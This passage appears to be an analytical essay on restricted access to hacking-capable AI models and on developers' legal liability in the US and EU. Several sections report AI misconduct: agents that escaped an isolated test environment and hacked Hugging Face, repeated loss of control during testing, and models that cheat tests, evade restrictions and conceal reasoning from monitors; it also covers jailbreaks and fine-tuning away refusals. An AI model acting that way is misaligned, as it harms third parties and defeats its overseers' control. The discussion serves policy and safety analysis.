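In June, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while the Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards removed. Fable relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that check for dangerous requests. When they flag a question about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. They also flag attempts to extract Fable's abilities to train a competing model. Anthropic reported that the classifiers flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

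This arrangement gives most customers most of the benefit without giving everyone the most dangerous skills. It depends on how well the safeguards resist "jailbreaks", tricks for getting around them. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of forbidden help, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress toward one in a short trial. Anthropic expected someone to succeed eventually and aimed to make success slow and expensive enough that it could detect the attackers and cut them off. It began keeping customers' data for 30 days to help do this.

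Later in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the government had given no specific written reason but seemed worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

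That is an argument from marginal risk. If the facts are as Anthropic described them, recalling Fable 5 did little to keep that ability from attackers. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government had not published the evidence others would need to check its judgment. Anthropic later restored both models. Because it had sold access instead of publishing the weights, it could almost immediately withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

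### Verifying the defenders

On October 6, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which had previously covered less capable models, and moved the Glasswing members into its highest tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating break-ins, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
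| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks and building attack tools | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organizations | Up to 25 | None; the US government helps review each case |

An individual applicant shows a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company supplies its registration details and, for the two higher tiers, confirms that it runs background checks. Denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data remain forbidden in every tier.

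Glasswing favored organizations whose failure would hurt the most people. The newer program admits applicants who can prove who they are and what security work they do. This helps independent researchers and the volunteers who maintain small but widely used software. It does less for a small online shop with no security staff, which still depends on its suppliers to fix the software it uses.

OpenAI has adopted a similar division. It released a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 to security researchers it had vetted. When it announced the coming release of its Astra model in September, it limited the strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers at first, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

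### Who should choose whom to protect first?

All eleven launch partners that Anthropic named are based in the United States, and most are very large. Julie Guirado, who objected that Anthropic had decided alone, also complained in Persuasion that it had "handpicked" the partners and that nobody had notified a regulator in advance. She argued that a private consortium could not be trusted with a danger to the whole public. The unauthorized access partly supported her doubts.

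The choice also had commercial consequences. Organizations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security company that can use the best model may find flaws and build products that its rivals cannot match. Selective access also lets Anthropic and OpenAI charge for a capability that they consider too dangerous to sell openly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed Anthropic's promotion of Mythos as "fear-based marketing". Altman runs a competitor, and Mozilla's 271 repairs are good evidence that the ability was real, but Anthropic could still profit from describing the danger.

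Anthropic has answered the criticism in several ways. It said in April that it had been discussing the model with US officials, though talking to officials is different from needing their permission. It also suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might eventually take over this kind of work. In June it explained its choice of new partners by estimating that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In December, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, its head of global affairs, called Glasswing an "initial effort" and the verification program a better approach. He added that governments should regulate AI, EdexLive reported.

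When not everyone can get access first, it is sensible to choose by the number of people an attack could reach. Repairs by an operating system's maker protect millions of outsiders, and that kind of benefit makes it fairer to expose them to the risk. The more serious complaint is that Anthropic wrote the criteria, applied them and published no independent check on the results. Under the present program, it can still narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after a week, but only to Anthropic.

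Letting officials decide would not by itself fix this. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives objected to the US government deciding access case by case and asked for clear rules. Anthropic made much the same complaint about the June order. It supports letting the government block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Published criteria and an outside appeal would improve the decision, whether a company or a government makes it. Until a law provides them, a developer could adopt both voluntarily.

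### The unilateralist's curse

Several developers may soon face the same choice Anthropic faced, and they will not all make the same decision. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg examined this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one member of a group can act for everyone, the action happens if a single member thinks it is a good idea. The group therefore acts too often, even if all its members are careful and mean well.

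Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and releasing any of them would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the question separately and has a 90% chance of reaching the right answer. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one wrongly releases its model. With ten developers, that chance rises to 65%. If the five instead voted and followed the majority, a harmful release would require at least three of them to be wrong, and the chance of that is below 1%.

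The calculation assumes the developers make their mistakes independently. If all five relied on the same misleading test, they could all be wrong together, and a vote would not help. Conversely, if any one developer could veto a release, five developers with the same 10% error rate would have a 41% chance of blocking models that were beneficial.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that the members of such a group share their evidence and, where possible, let the group or an accepted authority decide. Commercial or legal reasons may prevent competing developers from doing this. A company acting alone can still treat its rivals' caution as evidence. If others have held back a similar model, the company should ask what they noticed that it might have missed. The evidence is weaker when the rivals had another motive for holding back, such as charging more for exclusive access.

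The curse also limits what one cautious company can achieve. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and said some might release them without safeguards. According to Lawfare, the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the most advanced ones. Holding back Mythos therefore gave defenders months, rather than years, before the least worried developer with a similar model could decide whether to release it.

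### Open weights and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, tried to make an open-weight model less dangerous before releasing it. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by November 4. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed hacking material it had found in the model's training text and in the practice exercises that reward a model for good results, but kept the training in ordinary programming.

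Moonshot then compared the model with a similar version trained without the precautions. In a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the unfiltered version scored 90.5% and the released one 81.0%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The filtering reduced the model's hacking ability, but the released version kept about nine-tenths of the unfiltered version's score and still outperformed its predecessor. Hacking and programming skills overlap, so a developer that wants a model to excel at programming may be unable to remove much more of its hacking skill.

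Filtering training data still has an advantage over training a model to refuse dangerous requests, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, while knowledge the model never acquired is harder to add. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough to remove refusals. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the training data of small open-weight models. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such material, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. The same limit probably matters for hacking agents, which often look things up as they work.

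Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend the "absolute frontier" of hacking ability. This draws on the idea of marginal risk but may use the wrong baseline. For the owner of a vulnerable website, the useful comparison is with the tools attackers can get. The most capable hacking models in October included Mythos, which an ordinary criminal could not simply buy. An open-weight model could be weaker than Mythos and still be much stronger than anything that criminal already had.

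Outsiders can help establish how a model compares with those tools. Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. British and American government testers evaluated its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Releasing a model before its weights gives testers a chance to examine it while the developer can still decide to withhold the weights.

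Moonshot also argues that open weights help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. They can run the model without anyone's approval and without sending their code to another company. Attackers can start using the model on the same day, so an open-weight release gives defenders no head start unless the developer arranges one beforehand.

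### Can restricting access make the public less safe?

Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can move dangerous activity instead of preventing it. People who cannot use a supervised model may turn to a foreign provider or run a downloaded model on their own machines, where nobody can monitor them. Organizations outside the richest countries have fewer alternatives. A study Gomes cites found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, and only 30 of those had regions with specialized AI chips.

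Gomes supports the argument with evidence of people evading other restrictions. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips.

These cases show that people get around restrictions, but restrictions may still reduce harm. An employee who wants help with an email loses little by switching to another chatbot, but an attacker who cannot get Mythos and has to use a weaker model may no longer be able to break into a well-defended target. How much of the danger simply moves to another model depends on how good the substitute is, which a developer can test before deciding on a release.

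The argument is stronger for defenders whom a restriction shuts out. Anthropic conceded at Fable 5's launch that its cautious settings would block some legitimate security work. A researcher whom the model refuses may give up or move to an unmonitored model, while a determined criminal keeps trying. Gomes favors supervised alternatives to publishing everything, such as monitored cloud services with subsidized access, and safeguards built into the chips themselves. The verification program offers monitored access for security work. The quicker and cheaper such programs are, the fewer honest applicants will look elsewhere.

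### Models that stay inside the company

Withholding a model for safety prevents customers from misusing it, but an employee can still misuse it, an intruder can steal it, or the model itself can do damage. One of the OpenAI models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, had not yet been released.

Companies also use unreleased models internally. Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff were heavily using one it called Model 2 for coding, agentic tasks and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks. Such a model may affect the public indirectly, through the software it writes and the later models it helps to build.

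In November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest models. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarizes the report, which drew on more than two dozen sources. Employees worried that training by reward teaches models to cheat on tests and get around restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some thought the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

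Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* reported that several employees feared executives would put profit ahead of safety and had become "out of touch" with the risks. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own detriment. Business Today's *Stop training new models* reported that Anthropic had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen its security.

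Anthropic's answer is correct, and it means a developer needs to ask the same questions before using a model internally as before releasing it. Some of these questions are harder to answer when the model stays inside the company. Customers and independent researchers cannot discover its weaknesses, and outside defenders cannot prepare for an ability they have never heard of. The company keeps the benefits while strangers still bear part of the risk. It can reduce these problems by letting outsiders test the model and by telling the public what the model can do.

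The employees who want training to stop disagree with their colleagues about whether anyone can control such a model, even inside the company. If nobody can, restricting access comes too late, and the developer has to decide before it trains the model.

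## When must a developer pay a stranger harmed by its model?

If someone uses an AI model to hack an online shop, the shop has no contract with the developer, so it has to sue under tort law, which covers wrongs outside a contract. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that tort law requires no earlier relationship between the two sides. In the United States, it is mostly state law developed by judges. Few judges have decided cases about AI, so lawyers argue largely from cases about older products.

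A stranger harmed by a model would usually sue the developer for negligence. The stranger must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage for which the law allows compensation.

### Duty

Companies have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. According to an article in Lawfare, this duty does not come from a contract, and a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. California's Civil Code contains a similar rule, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", in the words of a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis.

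The duty is less certain when a criminal causes the harm. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that someone who did not create a danger generally has no duty to protect others from it, unless a special relationship exists, such as the one between a school and its pupils. A developer would argue that the hacker created the danger. The shop would reply that the developer helped create it by supplying a model that could do the hacking.

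New York's highest court rejected a similar argument against gun makers in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). It held that they owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained handguns, partly because so many people stood between the manufacturer and the shooter. A developer that sells access directly is in a weaker position than those gun makers, because it deals with the hacker and can close the account.

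### Breach

A developer breaches its duty only if it takes an unreasonable risk, as Fathom, an AI policy group, points out. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the invented example of a company with a new model, waiting a few months would have cost the company and its customers $50 million and reduced the expected harm by $100 million, so an immediate release would have been negligent. Juries seldom get figures this clear, and lawyers disagree about how far courts should rely on the formula.

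Courts also look at what other companies do, but a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried them. *Operational Agency* (2026) draws a comparison with AI safety logs and argues that a company with such logs must act on the warnings they contain.

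A developer's safety reports can also help a victim in court, because they show which dangers the company knew about. For instance, after announcing that Mythos could outperform nearly all human hackers, Anthropic would struggle to argue that hacking was an unforeseeable use. This might tempt developers to test less or write less down, but not knowing the dangers would give them little protection, because failing to test a powerful model can itself be negligent.

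### Causation

The shop must next show that the developer's carelessness made a difference. This is why marginal risk matters in court. If the hacker could have done the same damage with another model, the developer will argue that better safeguards would not have saved the shop. The shop also may not know which model to blame. In the $5,000 campaign, the main evidence of which model the hacker used was the name of a component on the hacker's control panel.

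Even if a developer's carelessness contributed to the harm, the law does not hold the developer responsible for every consequence. Courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable, and they sometimes treat a criminal's decision as a new cause that ends the earlier party's responsibility. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a developer could make this argument when a user jailbreaks its model.

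However, American courts generally do not excuse a defendant because of an intervening crime if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A building owner who ignores a broken lock after several burglaries cannot claim the next one was unforeseeable. The published reports of attacks with Cairn put developers in a similar position.

A developer can more credibly argue that it could not have foreseen the harm when a model does something harmful for the first time, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the New York Times in an article carried by The Indian Express. A court could answer that developers know models sometimes disobey instructions, even if nobody predicted the particular act. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that this broader view of foreseeability helps establish a duty, but argues that the harder problem of dividing blame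 among several parties remains.

The division can greatly change what the developer pays. Suppose a California shop has $1 million in recoverable economic losses, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the hacker, 20% to the developer and 20% to the shop for its weak passwords. The shop's share reduces its award to $800,000. In California, each wrongdoer is liable for all of a victim's economic losses, so if nobody can find the hacker, the developer may have to pay the full $800,000. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer would owe $200,000.

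### Damage

A hacked company may struggle most with the last element. Negligence law readily compensates people for injuries and damaged property, but often not for purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses near a months-long gas leak lost customers when thousands of residents moved away. The California Supreme Court barred them from recovering the lost income in negligence because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. The judges saw no workable way to decide which of the many affected businesses should qualify.

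A hacked shop may lose sales, pay investigators and send notices to customers even though none of its equipment broke. It could argue that corrupted data counts as damaged property, but American courts have disagreed with one another on this point in insurance disputes. A federal court in Arizona decided in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000) that physical damage could include the loss of a computer's data and functions. A federal appeals court held in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) that data and software were not tangible property.

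In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. This would help hacked companies without allowing claims from every business that loses money because of AI. But it would change the law, so a company suing now would have to persuade a court to adopt it.

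### Is a model a product?

A victim might avoid some of these difficulties by suing over a defective product. A manufacturer can be liable for some defects even if it took reasonable care, and the victim need not be the buyer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the California Supreme Court allowed a claim by people in another car after a new car apparently lost a part and hit theirs.

Courts have traditionally applied product liability law to physical goods. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after relying on a published guide, and a federal appeals court decided that the ideas in a book were not a product. An AI model is hard to classify because it produces text but can also operate machinery or break into a computer.

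*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known American case on the issue. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with its characters. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed, as the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment, and allowed a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested these conclusions.

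The ruling helps people who challenge a model's design, but in many states they must also show that a reasonable alternative design was available. They could use evidence such as Moonshot's comparison of its filtered Kimi model with an unfiltered version. However, product liability has a similar limit on purely financial loss, so a hacked shop could not recover its money just because the model counted as a product.

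Some lawyers want strict liability, which would make developers pay however careful they had been. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, compares advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which stays dangerous even when everyone takes precautions. The comparison is somewhat persuasive for tests of a model's hacking skill, which few companies run and which can fail badly. It is less persuasive for ordinary chatbots, because courts usually reserve strict liability for unusual activities. Porcaro also concedes that the rule has traditionally dealt with physical harm. Calo told Axios in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful.

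### The developer's own agents

The Hugging Face break-in is the simplest of the likely situations, because it involved no customer and no outside hacker. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, that about 700 agents carried out the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced five days later that its agents were responsible.

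Hugging Face would have a strong case on the first three elements of negligence. OpenAI chose the models, the task and the testing environment, so it cannot blame an intervening criminal. Legal experts told the New York Times that a court could find a developer negligent for damage from such a hack, particularly if the company knew its product could carry one out. The Times had also reported that OpenAI ignored employees who raised concerns about security during tests.

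OpenAI also could not escape a claim in California by arguing that the agents acted on their own. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the system's autonomy as a defense. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shared the fault.

The ordinary rules of evidence may similarly help victims elsewhere. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court could infer fault from the circumstances without examining the software. An agent's escape from a supposedly isolated test is arguably comparable. Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" that would establish this kind of inference in negligence law.

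Hugging Face would again have difficulty showing damage. Porcaro described the reported data loss, which consisted of the answers to a hacking test, as fairly benign. The company presumably spent money investigating and repairing its systems, but a court might treat some or all of that as purely financial loss.

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for financial loss if they have lost at least $5,000. However, it generally requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally, and according to an article on Mondaq, no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face. Victims also cannot sue under the act over negligently designed software. A victim can therefore have a good case that the developer was careless under negligence law and a loss that is recoverable under the act, but lack a complete claim under either.

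### A customer who misuses the model

If a paying customer directs the attack, the developer can blame the customer. OpenAI made this argument after a gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. WUSF's *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (2026) reports that, according to police, the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition and where on campus he could kill the most people, and received answers. The family of one victim, Tiru Chabba, is suing OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT did not encourage Ikner. *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026) quotes a statement to Engadget in which the company called the chatbot "a general-purpose tool".

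Because the victims suffered physical injuries, their families do not face the limit on recovering purely financial losses that a hacked shop would. The dispute is more likely to be about duty, breach and causation. Much depends on what the model's answers added to information that was easy to find, and on whether the conversation should have alerted the company.

A developer's legal position is weaker when it already knows that a customer is dangerous. Engadget reported that OpenAI had flagged the account of the person accused of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, but did not alert the police. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the province has since sued. In an American court, the plaintiffs could cite *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which required therapists to take reasonable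 steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatened. OpenAI could reply that it is not its users' therapist and cannot assess millions of conversations the way a therapist assesses one patient.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for what their users post. It probably protects AI developers less, because a chatbot generates its own answers and the developer cannot easily attribute them to another person, but courts have not settled the question.

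### A stranger who alters open weights

A victim's claim against the developer is hardest to make when someone downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to attack the victim. Legal experts told the New York Times that liability becomes less clear when people can change the model.

The developer could cite *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), in which a worker injured his hand in a plastic-molding machine after his employer cut a hole in its safety gate. New York's highest court ruled that the manufacturer was not liable for an injury caused by someone else's substantial change to a safe product, even though the manufacturer had reason to know about the change. Training away a model's refusals is a similar change.

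A victim would answer that the comparison assumes the original product was safe. A developer that relies on refusals alone may have released a dangerous model with a safeguard that is easy to remove. Some states also hold manufacturers responsible for alterations they should have foreseen. This argument is strongest when the developer skipped a precaution that would have survived the alteration, such as filtering its training data.

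A victim with a good case may still recover little. Someone attacked with a DeepSeek model would have to show that an American court had authority over a Chinese developer, and then collect any damages. Both steps would be easier against a rich American company that publishes its model's weights.

### Contracts that put responsibility on the customer

Developers also try to shift the cost through their terms of service. Dickinson Wright describes a major provider whose updated terms make its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a term binds the customer but not a stranger harmed by the model.

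American courts separated negligence from contract more than a century ago. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), a wheel collapsed on a car that Donald MacPherson had bought from a dealer. Buick argued that it owed him no duty because it had no contract with him. New York's highest court let him recover because a carelessly made car was foreseeably dangerous to people other than the dealer. A shop attacked through a customer's AI agent can similarly argue that the developer's agreement with the customer doesn't prevent the shop from suing the developer.

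The terms can still affect the case. A ban on hacking helps the developer show that it took some care, but it also shows that the developer expected people to try. If the shop is also a customer of the developer, the developer would probably argue that the shop had agreed to a limit on damages. The limit's wording would determine whether it covered an attack unrelated to the shop's own purchases.

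A bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn drafted in March would make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains. It would also treat a deployer that substantially modifies a model as a developer.

### The cases against developers

Public officials and campaign groups have brought most of the prominent actions over runaway AI agents. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, before the Hugging Face break-in, mainly over harm linked to ChatGPT. PPC Land (2026) counted ten claims in the complaint. After the break-in, he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside approval while the case continues (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*,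 2026).

On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a suit directly about the break-in. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

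The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating the industry more widely. Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over 'rogue' AI agents* reports that the agency plans to demand information from METR as well as from developers. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division on November 12, according to National Herald's *AI safety groups sue 5 tech giants, seek halt to development*.

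| Action | Main claims | What it seeks | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California against OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Court orders, return of money, surrender of profits, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant | Filed November 16; no ruling |
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation, public nuisance | Damages, surrender of profits, penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, limits on development and on use by minors | Request for a temporary order pending in mid-November |
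| FTC inquiry | Possible unfair or deceptive practices | Information and executives' testimony, which could lead to a case | Investigation; no charges |
| Nonprofits against five developers | Unfair competition, based partly on public nuisance | An order against developing or deploying new frontier models | Filed November 12; no ruling |

These cases could change how developers behave, but they offer little money to the companies that AI agents have hacked. California's unfair competition law lets courts order a business to change its conduct or return what it took, but does not provide ordinary damages. The penalties might also be small. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in California's suit, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement to a consumer separately.

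A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the community shares, such as its health or safety. The doctrine suits a danger spread across millions of people, none of whom has lost enough to sue alone. But judges would have to decide how much danger from AI development is unreasonable, and they may hesitate to do that without guidance from a legislature.

WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Florida's lawyers argue the state can get a temporary order more easily than a private plaintiff could. They say it needs to show only that it will probably win, not that it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. OpenAI said after the filing that it had already paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards.

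The nonprofits face a different obstacle, because California's unfair competition law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with harm from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so this part of the case is plausible. Persuading a judge to stop five companies from developing frontier AI will be much harder.

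Another nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack, relying on unfair competition law and California's computer-crime statute. Dickinson Wright notes that OpenAI is contesting the suit and has pointed to the technical report it published and its decision to hold back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

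Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to remove the difficulty over intent. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on October 1, would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to install reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also ask courts to stop violations.

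The bill could help Hugging Face considerably. OpenAI was deliberately testing its models' hacking skills, so the main dispute would be whether its safeguards were reasonable. If victims could recover the same financial losses as under the present act, they would also avoid one of the major limits of negligence law.

Developers could fairly object to the threat of prison for failing to meet a standard nobody has yet defined. It is especially unclear which safeguards count as reasonable for open weights. Hawley argued at a Senate hearing that companies would train their agents more carefully if they knew they would be liable, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Congress has not passed the bill, and President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation.

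Other proposals in Congress would allow broader claims. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin have proposed classifying AI systems as products by statute, which would settle the issue *Garcia* left open.

### Google's AI summaries in Munich

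In June 2026, a court in Munich held Google liable for false statements about others in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued that users could check the information and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026).

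Search engines and social networks have often avoided liability by arguing that the words on their pages belong to someone else. *Are Tech Giants Like Google & Meta Losing Their Legal Immunity* (Southall, 2026) explains that the Munich court treated Google's AI summaries as the company's own statements. The ruling matters to anyone a summary falsely accuses, including people who don't use Google. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario because one of its summaries wrongly identified him as a sex offender.

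The reasoning is strongest when the company itself publishes what its AI writes. Google built the model and the summary feature, and placed the result at the top of its own page. When a customer uses a developer's model to write something false or to attack a website, the developer has a much better argument that someone else is responsible.

### The EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An AI developer can be liable as a manufacturer even if it was not careless, but the victim must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Older products stay under the 1985 directive unless someone substantially modifies them.

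The revised rules make these things easier to prove. A claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causation once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can challenge these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defense.

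An intervening crime is a weaker defense under the directive than in an American negligence case. If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, that act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. The victim still has to establish the defect, and courts have not decided whether a model's ability to help a criminal attack someone makes it defective.

The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a small model for free would normally be exempt, but a company that builds that model into a paid product could be liable for its defects. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large developer that publishes weights while selling access to the same model. The developer could argue that the free files are separate from its paid service, while a claimant could argue that they help promote it.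 The model may also not count as open source if its license restricts how people use the weights.

Hacked businesses gain little from the directive, because it compensates only individuals. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used professionally. A shop could not claim for lost sales or the cost of repairing its website. Its customers could also claim little if a thief copied their card details, because the directive does not count a leak as destruction of data and does not cover purely financial loss.

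A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped businesses more. Companies as well as individuals could have brought fault-based claims under it. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

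A hacked European business therefore depends mainly on national law, usually that of the country where the damage occurs. French law allows compensation for purely financial loss in principle. German negligence law generally requires harm to a specific protected interest, such as health or property, so the same attack could support a claim in France but not in Germany.

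## What must a developer do for the public before any harm occurs?

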